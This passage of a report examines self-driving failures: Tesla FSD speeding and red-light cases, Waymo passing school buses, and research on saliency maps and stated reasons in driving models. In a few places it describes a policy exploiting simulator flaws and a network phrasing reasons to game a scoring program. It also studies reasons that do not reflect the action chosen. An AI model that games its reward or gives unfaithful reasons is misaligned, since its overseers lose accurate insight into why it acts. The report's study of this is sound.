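Tesla also trained a network to generate the video that a car's eight cameras would record in response to the car's actions. Engineers can use it to replay an old failure with a new driving network. In Elluswamy's example, an earlier version had passed too close to a pedestrian who came out from behind a car, and a newer one moved aside much sooner. Engineers can also change one thing in a recorded scene, for example by making another vehicle cut in, and keep the rest the same.

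This simulator gives Tesla a way to correct a habit without finding drivers who lack it. Elluswamy said it can be used for reinforcement learning. A developer could penalise every rolling stop in simulation, even if full stops are rare in the recordings. The policy might then exploit flaws in the generated video, as comma.ai's networks did in that company's older simulators.

### What former labellers told Reuters

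Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla labellers and a former self-driving engineer for an investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished in May. The labellers had marked good and bad driving in video from cars using FSD and reported problems to engineers. They described cars that failed to pull over for emergency vehicles, gave motorcyclists too little space or didn't brake on motorway exits.

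Five of them said that the clips regularly showed speeding and that engineers and managers treated it as a low priority. One recalled a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Another employee said that cars regularly exceeded limits by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced "Mad Max", a more aggressive driving mode.

If this account is right, Tesla knew about the speeding and chose to work on other things first, unlike the developers in the cases described so far, who did not know what their network had learned. However, the account doesn't show that the network learned to speed from customers. The increase after "Mad Max" suggests that a deliberate setting caused at least the most extreme cases.

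Four of the labellers also said that managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project followed a video in which light reflected from a passenger's watch blinded a camera, and another followed reports of cars failing to stop at railway crossings. Choosing projects this way favours dramatic faults that someone has filmed over faults that rarely make the news, such as driving 8 mph too fast on a quiet street.

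Much of the work focused on particular places. Before Tesla presented its Cybercab at a film studio near Los Angeles in October 2024, staff tested the cars there every night for weeks, from 6 p.m. until dawn. Labellers spent hundreds of hours annotating kerbs and road markings along the route. In the six months before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, the labelling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 and worked mainly on that launch. One former employee said the service area was small so that Tesla could train the cars for specific manoeuvres on specific streets.

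For the training data, this means adding many examples from a few roads. That can make the cars much better on those roads, but good driving there is poor evidence of how they will do elsewhere. Naumann and colleagues kept their training and test areas separate for this reason. Musk had said that Tesla's approach needed no detailed local maps. Four of the former employees told Reuters that safely expanding the service could take years. Tesla has since expanded the service well beyond Austin, so local preparation has not prevented expansion, although the number of areas doesn't show how much work each one took.

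Two of the labellers said each update improved some behaviours and made others worse. Screens in the Utah office showed the miles between driver interventions, and one former employee said the figure went "up and down like the stock market". Reweighting could cause this, as could ordinary differences between training runs or changes in where customers drove.

These interviews are the best public evidence about how Tesla handles its data, but Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to detailed questions. Labellers saw only the clips that managers assigned to them, many of them probably because something had gone wrong. They can therefore report that certain faults occurred and how managers reacted, but not how often the faults occurred per mile.

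### Why a car speeds

When a self-driving car speeds, an obvious explanation is that it copied human drivers, most of whom speed. It may also be using the wrong speed limit, or its developer may have allowed it to exceed the limit, and each of these causes would leave different evidence.

| Cause | Expected behaviour | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Copied habit | The car drives about as fast as local drivers, even when it has the correct limit | The speed falls after retraining without speeding drivers |
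| Wrong limit | The car keeps to a limit that doesn't apply | The speed falls when engineers correct the limit and change nothing else |
| Deliberate setting | The speed changes with the driving mode | Repeated drives on the same street in each mode show a regular difference |

The causes can also combine. If a car uses a speed limit that is too high and its mode allows 10% over that limit, it will exceed the true limit for both reasons. A mode could itself be learned if developers trained it on clips of faster drivers.

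A test in Belgium shows how hard they are to tell apart from the outside. Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 kilometres over three days in July 2026. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) covered the results in September, and they received wider attention in November.

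Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* that the car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested, at an average of 44 km/h. Landymore (2026) adds in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* that the screen showed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones. It often displayed 50 km/h moments after the car had correctly identified a 30 km/h sign.

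The headline *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) jokingly presents these faults as human habits, but the wrong limit on the screen explains the speeding at least as well. An average of 44 km/h is well above 30 but below 50, as one would expect from a car keeping to the limit it displayed. The cameras seem to have read the signs correctly, so the error probably arose later, for example when the software combined the sign with map data or decided how far the limit applied.

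Even so, the displayed limit can't be the whole explanation. If the screen was wrong in 90% of the zones and the car sped in 55%, then in at least 35% of the zones the screen was wrong and the car did not speed. Traffic, narrow streets or parked cars may have slowed it there. The network may also have set its speed mainly from the look of the street, as human drivers often do, and made little use of the displayed limit.

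Johanna.be could learn more by measuring the speed of other cars on the same streets. If they also averaged 44 km/h, it would be more plausible that the network had copied human drivers. Tesla said in a study published in September that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic. A network that had copied human drivers would do that, but so would one with a written instruction to keep up with the car ahead.

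Tesla could settle the question with its simulator. Engineers could take a recording from one of these zones, change only the sign from 30 to 50, and see whether the planned speed changed. They could then restore the sign and make the street look wider. If the planned speed changed with the width but not with the sign, the network would have learned to set its speed by the look of the road.

The Belgian test also found that the car repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids it, and the supervising driver sometimes had to abort the manoeuvre. The car did not display the correct speed limit on any of the six cycle streets tested. The overtaking seems more likely to come from a gap in the training data than from copying drivers who break the rule, though Belgian drivers may break it too. Overtaking a cyclist is legal and common in most places, so a network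 trained mainly elsewhere would have few examples of streets where it is forbidden. According to EVwire, Belgium's 5,000-kilometre test of FSD included cycle streets because they were among the situations that differ from Dutch roads. The Netherlands was the first European country to approve the system.

Johanna.be also found the car cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, often yielding before it had to. This fits poorly with the idea that it had simply learned to drive aggressively.

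Some faults are easier to classify because people hardly ever make them. In a researcher's 100-day test of FSD in Australia, the car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached a small local bridge (University of Queensland, 2026). Ordinary drivers cross the bridge without difficulty, so the car can't have copied the weaving from them. The researcher blamed markings and layouts that confuse the system. The car also had trouble with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those near schools, which require a camera to read the sign and the software to work out whether the limit is in force.

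### Red lights and the federal investigation

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. Most of the reports involved cars running red lights or entering the oncoming lane. Others involved cars going straight from a turn-only lane, which was also one of the reasons for the February 2023 recall, so the same offence had occurred with both hand-written planning and a learned planner.

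Copying human drivers is a weaker explanation for FSD running red lights than for its rolling stops, because few drivers run red lights and graders would notice those who did. One complaint suggests a perception problem: in 2024, a driver in Houston told NHTSA that FSD "is not recognizing traffic signals" (Carrier Management, 2025).

In some of the crashes, however, the car stopped completely and then drove into the junction while the light was still red. It had probably stopped for the light or for the traffic waiting there. It may then have mistaken another lane's green light for its own, or it may have learned a shortcut, such as setting off when the cars beside it do. Engineers could test for the shortcut by replaying the scene with those cars removed.

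Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA took this as a sign that the fault might be repeatable, and understood that Tesla had since dealt with it at that junction. Recurrence in one place suggests a local cause, such as the position of the lights or an error in the map, more than a general habit, which should appear at junctions everywhere. If the position of the lights is the cause, a correction limited to this junction would leave the fault at others with the same arrangement.

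By December the number of reports had risen to 80. NHTSA asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), for much of the evidence that would distinguish between the possible causes. For each crash, it requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include how the system classified the lights, signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were accurate, whether they conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do.

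Such a timeline can show whether the system misread a light. If the log shows that the system classified a red light correctly but still planned to drive on, the system didn't simply fail to detect the light. The log doesn't show why the network produced that plan. To explain the plan, investigators would need to know what similar situations the training data contained and how drivers behaved in them. NHTSA didn't specifically ask for this information in its questions.

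NHTSA asked Tesla to list every relevant change to the system, with the reason for it and its effect on the number of violations. If Tesla answered that it had removed or reweighted certain training clips and that violations had then fallen, that would be good evidence that the data were at fault. The evidence would be stronger if the update had changed nothing else.

The investigation was still one of four active ones in May 2026, according to Reuters. It began as a preliminary evaluation, the first step before NHTSA can seek a recall. A separate investigation, into crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility, has moved to the next stage, an engineering analysis, according to NHTSA. In October 2026 the regulator also began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner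 supplied three links to videos. A video can show that a car was speeding, but not whether it missed the sign, misjudged the time of day or learned to speed from human drivers.

The public may see little of what Tesla tells the regulator, because companies can ask NHTSA to leave confidential business information out of the version it publishes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies the crashes from federal records, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn from those records about the causes.

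## Waymo at crosswalks and school buses, 2024 to 2026: correcting a fault that is already known

Waymo's best-documented fault is that its robotaxis drove past school buses while children were getting on or off. Waymo attributed this to a conflict between two parts of its software. Outsiders often suspect a different cause when a Waymo car breaks a traffic law, which is that it learned to do so from human drivers, as Tesla's cars learned rolling stops. Waymo corrected the software conflict in November 2025, but its cars kept passing school buses illegally.

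### Learned models, priorities and remote workers

Waymo calls its system "ML-primary" in the post *The Waymo Driver's Rapid Learning Curve*. Machine-learning models recognise objects, interpret the scene and help make the driving "smooth and human-like". The post also describes a perception system that detects sirens and flashing lights so that the car can yield to emergency vehicles.

Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives a few details about how the car then decides what to do. One part of the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Other features keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. When the system is uncertain, it can also send a question to a remote worker.

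Waymo doesn't explain in either document which of these parts are neural networks and which are hand-written code, or whether a separate check can overrule a learned plan. This limits what anyone outside the company can conclude from a car's behaviour, because several different faults could make it pass a school bus.

| What goes wrong | Could the training data be the cause? |
|---|---|
| The system doesn't recognise the flashing lights or the stop arm | Yes, if the recordings lack similar buses or have wrong labels |
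| It misjudges what another road user intends to do | Yes, if a trained model makes the prediction |
| It gives priority to the wrong goal | Only if it learned its priorities from recordings |
| A remote worker gives a wrong answer | No, though better training might have made the question unnecessary |

### Three stops in ten at a marked crosswalk

In December 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist for the *Washington Post*, tested Waymo's cars at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. He took one step off the kerb, stopped, and waited to see whether the approaching car would stop. In more than 20 attempts, the cars stopped about three times in ten. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* quotes his account.

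Fowler could not work out why Waymo's cars stopped for him at some times and not others. Crossing with a second person or putting one foot into the street worked only sometimes, in both heavy and light traffic. Darting into the street did make the cars stop. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes a passage saying that cars also drove past while he was stuck on a small median halfway across. The speed limit there was 35 mph, and many human drivers in his video didn't stop either.

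With about 20 attempts, the true rate of stopping could be anywhere from 15% to 50%. All the attempts were at one crosswalk, so they don't show how Waymo's cars behave elsewhere. But Fowler filmed more than a dozen failures to stop within a week, so they were clearly not rare at that crosswalk.

Waymo replied that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, and the speed and closeness of other vehicles. It added that a Waymo might not stop if the cars beside it don't yield. The company did not admit to breaking any law but acknowledged an "opportunity for continued improvement". Fowler objected that California law requires drivers to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whatever they predict the person will do.

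One argument for considering the other cars is that if a robotaxi stops and the car in the next lane doesn't, a pedestrian who steps out from in front of the robotaxi may be hit. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who researches the safety of self-driving cars, thought the robotaxis should stop anyway, arguing that stopping conspicuously for people on the crosswalk might encourage other drivers to do the same. Fowler's test can't show which effect is larger.

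### Copied drivers or a prediction that makes itself true

Waymo thus confirmed that its cars predict whether a pedestrian will cross and take nearby traffic into account, but it did not say that they had learned from human drivers to ignore crosswalks. That claim is popular, and The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* later made a similar claim that Waymo's cars appeared to be picking up dangerous human habits as the company made them more assertive.

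Waymo's reply fits what Fowler observed at least as well. He took one step and then stood still, so he gave no sign of moving forward. When he darted out, he was visibly moving forward, and the cars stopped.

Even if the cars never copied a driver's actions, human driving could still have affected them through their predictions. Suppose the recordings include 100 pedestrians who step off the kerb and wait. In 70 cases the driver continues and the pedestrian keeps waiting. In the other 30 the driver stops and the pedestrian crosses. A network trained on these recordings to predict what pedestrians do will learn that a waiting pedestrian probably won't cross, and tests on held-out recordings will confirm it.

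The 70 pedestrians waited because the drivers didn't stop for them. If a robotaxi uses the prediction that a pedestrian will wait to decide whether to stop, it will drive on, the pedestrian will wait, and the prediction will be correct. Every label in these recordings is accurate. To avoid the error, developers would have to train the network to predict what the pedestrian would do if the car stopped, or make the car stop for anyone on the crosswalk regardless of the prediction. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its cars had this fault. Its engineers could check by replaying Fowler's attempts in simulation, first with the neighbouring cars removed and then with the pedestrian walking steadily.

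### From a video in Atlanta to a recall

A US school bus that is picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a stop sign attached to its left side. Passing it is illegal in all 50 states.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued along its left side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

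The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its recordings. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district's bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo. But the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers who broke the law. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the cameras filmed 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

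Waymo was also investigating. Through its monitoring, it identified a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September and then driven on too early. In October its engineers analysed a rise in such events and found a cause, which the company described in its recall report to NHTSA. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the system could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive on to get out of the way.

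The features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles existed before the fault, which appeared only with a software release dated 20 August. Most of the cars received that release in mid-September. It changed how the system predicts the intentions of other road users, and because of the new predictions, the system wrongly determined that the car was in the way.

If a trained model made these predictions, a change in its training data may have contributed. Waymo doesn't say that it did, and the fault Waymo describes could have occurred without any faulty recordings. The new method may have predicted other traffic better on average. An engineer who looked only for bad clips of school buses could have missed the cause.

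Waymo installed a correction in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over not blocking other vehicles. On 10 December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which involved no further software because every car already had the update. Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault.

### Violations that the recall did not explain

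Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The district had counted 19 violations by then, so at least seven are missing from Waymo's list. Some of the missing violations may have happened before most cars had the August release.

Other illegal passes may have had a different cause. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that the company's explanation doesn't match many of the videos, in which the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down. The recall report covers only cars that were "stopped or stopping". Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, stopping and then going, and that some didn't stop at all.

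A car that never slows may have failed to recognise the bus's signals, which would be a perception fault. A car that stops and then goes may have learned to treat the stop arm like an ordinary stop sign, which is far more common but allows drivers to proceed after stopping. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman gives this difference in meaning as an example of what end-to-end learning may handle badly. He presents it as a possibility, and Waymo's explanation accounts for at least some of the behaviour.

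The district soon reported that the correction had failed, but its first evidence was weak. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place, and a lawyer for the district replied that five of the 19 violations had happened since then. All 19 happened by 14 November, and the last cars did not receive the update until 17 November, so the five may have involved cars with the old software. The district also demanded that Waymo stop operating in Austin during school bus hours, and the company refused.

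Later violations provide better evidence. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. The district had recorded 19 violations in roughly the first 12 weeks, about 1.5 a week, and recorded five more in the next nine weeks, about 0.6 a week. Some of those nine weeks were school holidays, so the real improvement was probably smaller, but the figures are consistent with Waymo's statement that its performance had improved materially.

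Koopman calculates that Waymo's cars did far worse than human drivers. He puts the company's Austin fleet at about 200 cars, so 24 violations amount to 12 per 100 cars, compared with roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers. The comparison is rough because a robotaxi may be on the road all day, while most private cars are parked. If each robotaxi drove ten times as far as a private car during school bus hours, most of the gap would disappear. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The company also cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries, but this doesn't measure how often its cars stop for buses.

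The district's police found that about 98% of drivers cited for passing a bus were not cited again that semester. Waymo's cars in Austin received 24 citations, but they all used the same driving system, so in effect they were a single driver.

### A correct stop and a wrong answer

In the violation on 12 January, the car passed a school bus for a reason that had little to do with the recalled fault. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, described the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

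The bus had stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then passed it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on past the stop arms.

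This account shows that the car stopped correctly and that a person gave a wrong answer to its query, but not why the system sent the query. It was a clear day, so poor visibility is an unlikely reason. The lights or stop arms may have been unfamiliar to the system, or it may have had difficulty reconciling an active school bus with the cars driving past it.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding. The NTSB has described a remote worker's mistake but has not determined the probable cause of this incident or the others. A better-trained perception system might have recognised the signals without help, and a stricter procedure might have required a second worker to confirm the first one's answer.

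### Four hours with seven school buses

In early December 2025 Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the use of school buses and a parking lot so that it could record the buses. Waymo brought two cars and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session, which Waymo described as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations after the session.

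This sequence doesn't show that the new recordings were useless, because Waymo has not announced whether it trained a network on them, used them only for testing, or put a resulting change into its cars before the December violations. In January it said it was still reviewing what it had learned from the session, and in March it was still working with the district on tests to better understand the lighting of stop arms.

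Four hours is also a short time to cover the ways school buses differ. Recording each of the seven buses from four directions, in daylight, at dusk and in darkness, would have required 7 × 4 × 3 = 84 combinations. Two cars recording for four hours would have had less than six minutes for each, even if the light had changed when needed. A parking lot also lacks much of what happens around a bus on the road, such as children crossing and impatient drivers overtaking.

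Recordings from normal operation would include school buses with their signals on, but buses use these signals only briefly, mostly before and after school. Waymo reports that its cars encounter an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles, or hundreds of times a day, but it gives no such figure for school buses with their signals on. Even if encounters with these buses are fairly common, the system fails in far fewer of them, and recordings of those failures are the most useful for training and for checking a correction.

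Waymo's interest in light patterns suggests that it thought differences between buses mattered, but neither the company nor an investigator has shown that these differences caused any violation. If they did, training on one manufacturer's lights might not have helped with another's, because a network could learn the position or rhythm of particular lamps instead of learning to recognise stop signals in general. Engineers could test for this by leaving all recordings of one manufacturer's lights out of the training data and checking whether the network still recognises that manufacturer's stop signals.

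The need to retest other driving behavior after a correction is better established. According to Waymo, the original fault appeared after a change to a different part of the system, which predicts what other road users will do. A correction can also cause faults in other behavior. If engineers train the cars to wait longer for flashing red lights, for example, they also have to check that the cars still move aside for a fire engine. Waymo says it validated the November update before installing it, but its cars still passed school buses afterwards.

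### The investigations in late 2026

The violations continued into the spring. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added one on 25 March to its investigation. The board opened the case in January and was still investigating in November. Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The board can recommend changes but cannot order a recall.

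On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which is a review of whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

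In Austin's published counts, most of the violations came before the update, so NHTSA must have information about others. The totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so it is unclear whether the rate went up or down. The fault existed for about two months before Waymo finished installing the update, and the recall query came nearly a year after that. If there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next ten, for example, most would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 3. Even with such a decrease, the update would not have solved the problem.

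Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation depends on someone recording the offence. Austin has cameras on its buses, whereas the reports from Atlanta have depended on people who happened to be watching.

### Adding a rule or adding recordings

Stopping for a school bus, like stopping fully at a stop sign, is well suited to a written rule. A programmer can write "stay stopped while the stop arm is out" without collecting any recordings, whereas more training data would have to outweigh the many examples of cars moving off after a stop. Waymo's November update has the effect of such a rule, since it prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over not blocking other vehicles.

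But the rule works only if the system detects that the stop arm is out. If perception misses the signals in one encounter out of 100, a fleet that meets 1,000 loading buses a week will pass about ten of them illegally, however strict the rule is. The rule also couldn't have prevented the violation on 12 January once the system had accepted the answer that the signals were off. Better recognition requires correctly labelled recordings of many kinds of bus, so Waymo's data collection makes sense even if the company uses a written rule for the decision to stop.

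Koopman suggests treating every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off, whatever its lights show. The system would then need to recognise only the bus. But a car might wait indefinitely behind an empty bus parked for the day. Someone would have to decide when the car may leave, and if that person were a remote worker, the mistake of 12 January could happen again. Koopman also proposes keeping the cars away from known bus stops at the scheduled times until Waymo has solved the problem. This would reduce the danger without retraining, but it would also reduce service.

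Rules can also conflict. A police officer may wave a car past a school bus that has broken down with its lights flashing, and an ambulance may need the lane where the car is waiting. Ten rules form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs that could conflict, and 50 rules form 1,225. The original school bus fault was a conflict between stopping for a bus and not blocking one.

Waymo has had similar trouble in other driving situations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company said its cars might drive at speed into motorway construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Four months later, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after cars had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

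Recordings are more useful for judging whether someone on the kerb is about to cross or is waiting for a friend, which depends on posture and movement. But Fowler had already stepped onto the crosswalk, so a written rule to stop would have been simpler and closer to the law than a prediction of whether he would keep walking.

To decide which correction a failure needs, Waymo's engineers could replay it in simulation and supply the correct state of the bus's lights and stop arm. If the car then stays stopped, the fault lies in perception, and more varied recordings are likely to help. If it still drives on despite having this information, the engineers should examine its predictions and priorities before collecting more recordings of buses.

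## Tracing a behaviour back to its training examples: experiments with saliency maps, stated reasons and data attribution

Replaying a failure in simulation may show engineers which part of a driving system went wrong, but not which training recordings led to the error. Researchers have tried several ways to answer that question. Saliency maps mark the regions of an image that most affect a network's output. Some newer driving networks generate a written reason before they plan a path. Data attribution examines the recordings themselves, estimating how a behaviour would differ if particular examples had been left out of training.

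### Maps of what affects the steering

Pomerleau found ALVINN's reliance on grass by drawing its weights as pictures, but PilotNet had too many layers for that. In 2017 its developers published a way to compute a saliency map. PilotNet's first five layers are convolutional, meaning each slides small filters across its input and records how strongly they respond at each place. The method averages the responses within each layer into one grid. It enlarges the last and coarsest grid to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two cell by cell, and repeats this until it reaches the camera image. A region stays bright only if it drew strong responses in every layer. A region with an average response of 0.8 in all five layers ends at 0.8⁵, or 0.33, but if one of those responses drops to 0.1, it ends at 0.04.

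The maps highlighted lane lines, road edges, other cars and roadside bushes. A network can respond strongly to a region without that affecting the steering, so the developers shifted the highlighted regions sideways and left the rest of the image in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, whereas shifting only the rest had a much smaller effect. Bojarski and colleagues later used a saliency map to show which parts of a snowy New Jersey road had most influenced PilotNet's path.

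Jinkyu Kim and John Canny, at the University of California, Berkeley, built a similar test into their own method the same year. Their network learned to weight each region of the image, so that regions with a low weight contributed little to the steering. They then masked the heavily weighted regions one at a time and checked how much worse the steering prediction became, using three datasets totalling 16 hours of driving. Masking some of the regions made no real difference to the prediction, so they removed those from the map of weighted regions. A network designed to show which parts of the image affect its steering can therefore also highlight parts that don't.

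Saliency maps can also help predict when a planner will make errors. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) computed them for UniAD and two other planners on nuScenes, treating the six camera views as one large image. Signs that a planner relied too heavily on a few regions correlated with larger path errors and helped predict collisions. The method runs the planner many times for each scene, so it is too slow to use in a moving car.

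But a saliency map describes one image and one finished network, and contains no information about the training. Suppose a map highlights the bushes beside a road. Nearly all the training roads may have had bushes, or the lane lines may have been too worn to follow wherever bushes grew. The map doesn't provide either explanation, so an engineer has to guess and then search the recordings for roads without bushes. A map may also highlight the right object without showing which feature of it the network used. When PilotNet steered by the angle of poles in distorted images, a map that highlighted a pole would have seemed to show a sensible landmark.

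### Training a network to give reasons

A written reason could give more information than a saliency map. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images into text and a driving path. It generates a short reason for its action, for instance that it is moving right to avoid construction barriers, and then plans about six seconds of driving.

To teach it this, NVIDIA prepared 700,000 video segments with written reasons. Human annotators first watched only the two seconds before the driver's decision and listed what might have influenced it. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list and wrote a reason using only items from their first list. This avoided a fault in older datasets, whose explanations could include events from after the decision. People checked roughly a tenth of the data, and language models such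 as GPT-5 labelled the rest by a similar procedure.

Annotators assign labels of this kind without asking the driver, so a label records only why the annotator thinks the driver acted. The judgement is also hard to make. In *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafted diagrams of what was affecting a car in nuScenes scenes, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of the 3,189 diagrams. In one example, a green light is the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car is irrelevant.

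The Alpamayo team found that imitating such labels often produced a reason that did not match the path. They therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the network produces several answers for the same scene and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One part of the score came from a language model that compared the reason with the label. For another part, a program translated the planned path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", and compared them with the intention stated in the text. The network got 1 point if both speed and steering matched and 0 otherwise.

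| Training of a small version (0.5 billion weights) | Quality of reasons (0 to 5) | Agreement of reason and path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| … plus reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| … plus reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

Rewarding the network only for good reasons improved the text but made it agree less with the driving. The reward for agreement reversed this. Some of the gain in agreement may be superficial, because a network can raise its score by phrasing its reasons in a way the matching program recognises.

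Learning to give reasons improved the driving. Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of 75 difficult simulated scenarios, compared with 17% for a network trained on the same clips without reasons. Neither this improvement nor the agreement score shows that the stated reason causes the action. A pedestrian in view could lead one part of the network to write "pedestrian" and another part to brake, so the text and the action would agree even if the text had no effect on the braking.

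### Changing the reason to see whether the car follows

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call a reason functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the network chose its action. They compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged whether the reasons fitted the scene. After training, the planned path often moved closer to the human driver's even when the reason had stayed the same or become worse. Better reasons were still weakly associated with better steering.

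Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic to check each step in the chain from scene to description, justification, decision and path. A planner trained with this critic as its reward was 1.6 times as responsive to artificial scenes with rare hazards as a leading planner. They acknowledge that a network could pass every check and still compute its path without using the text. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which proposes monitoring whether the stated reason matches the path while the car drives, has the same limit.

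A direct test is to replace a network's stated reason and leave everything else unchanged. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber ran this test on three networks in the CARLA simulator (*VLADriveBench*, 2026). As a control, they first replaced each reason with an exact copy of itself, which changed nothing.

ORION was the network whose reasons and actions agreed most often overall. When the Uber team inserted a reason that had made it brake, the distance it planned to travel over three seconds fell by 0.44 metres on average. With the words of that reason shuffled into nonsense, the fall was 0.43 metres, and with the single word "depicts" repeated, it was 0.85 metres. The text affected ORION's driving but its meaning did not, and checking whether reasons and actions agreed could not have shown this.

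Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to R1, did respond to the meaning of inserted reasons. On an empty street, a reason about a car ahead made it cover 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. Other trials added an obstacle to the scene and inserted the false statement that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The statement had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car in the lane. Without the false statement, the network stopped every time. A reason that controls the driving is more useful as an explanation, but a mistake in it is also more dangerous. Alpamayo had trained on real video, so CARLA's images were unfamiliar and it probably relied on the text more than it would on a real road.

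Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, repeated the experiment on 349 real driving events from a dataset released by NVIDIA. Any change of wording can disturb a network a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras for comparison. The table gives the average change in the planned path.

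| Change | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rewritten by a language model | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | 0.26 m |
| Decision negated by a fixed template | 0.60 m | 0.10 m | 0.04 m |
| Decision copied from another scene | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 0.11 m |
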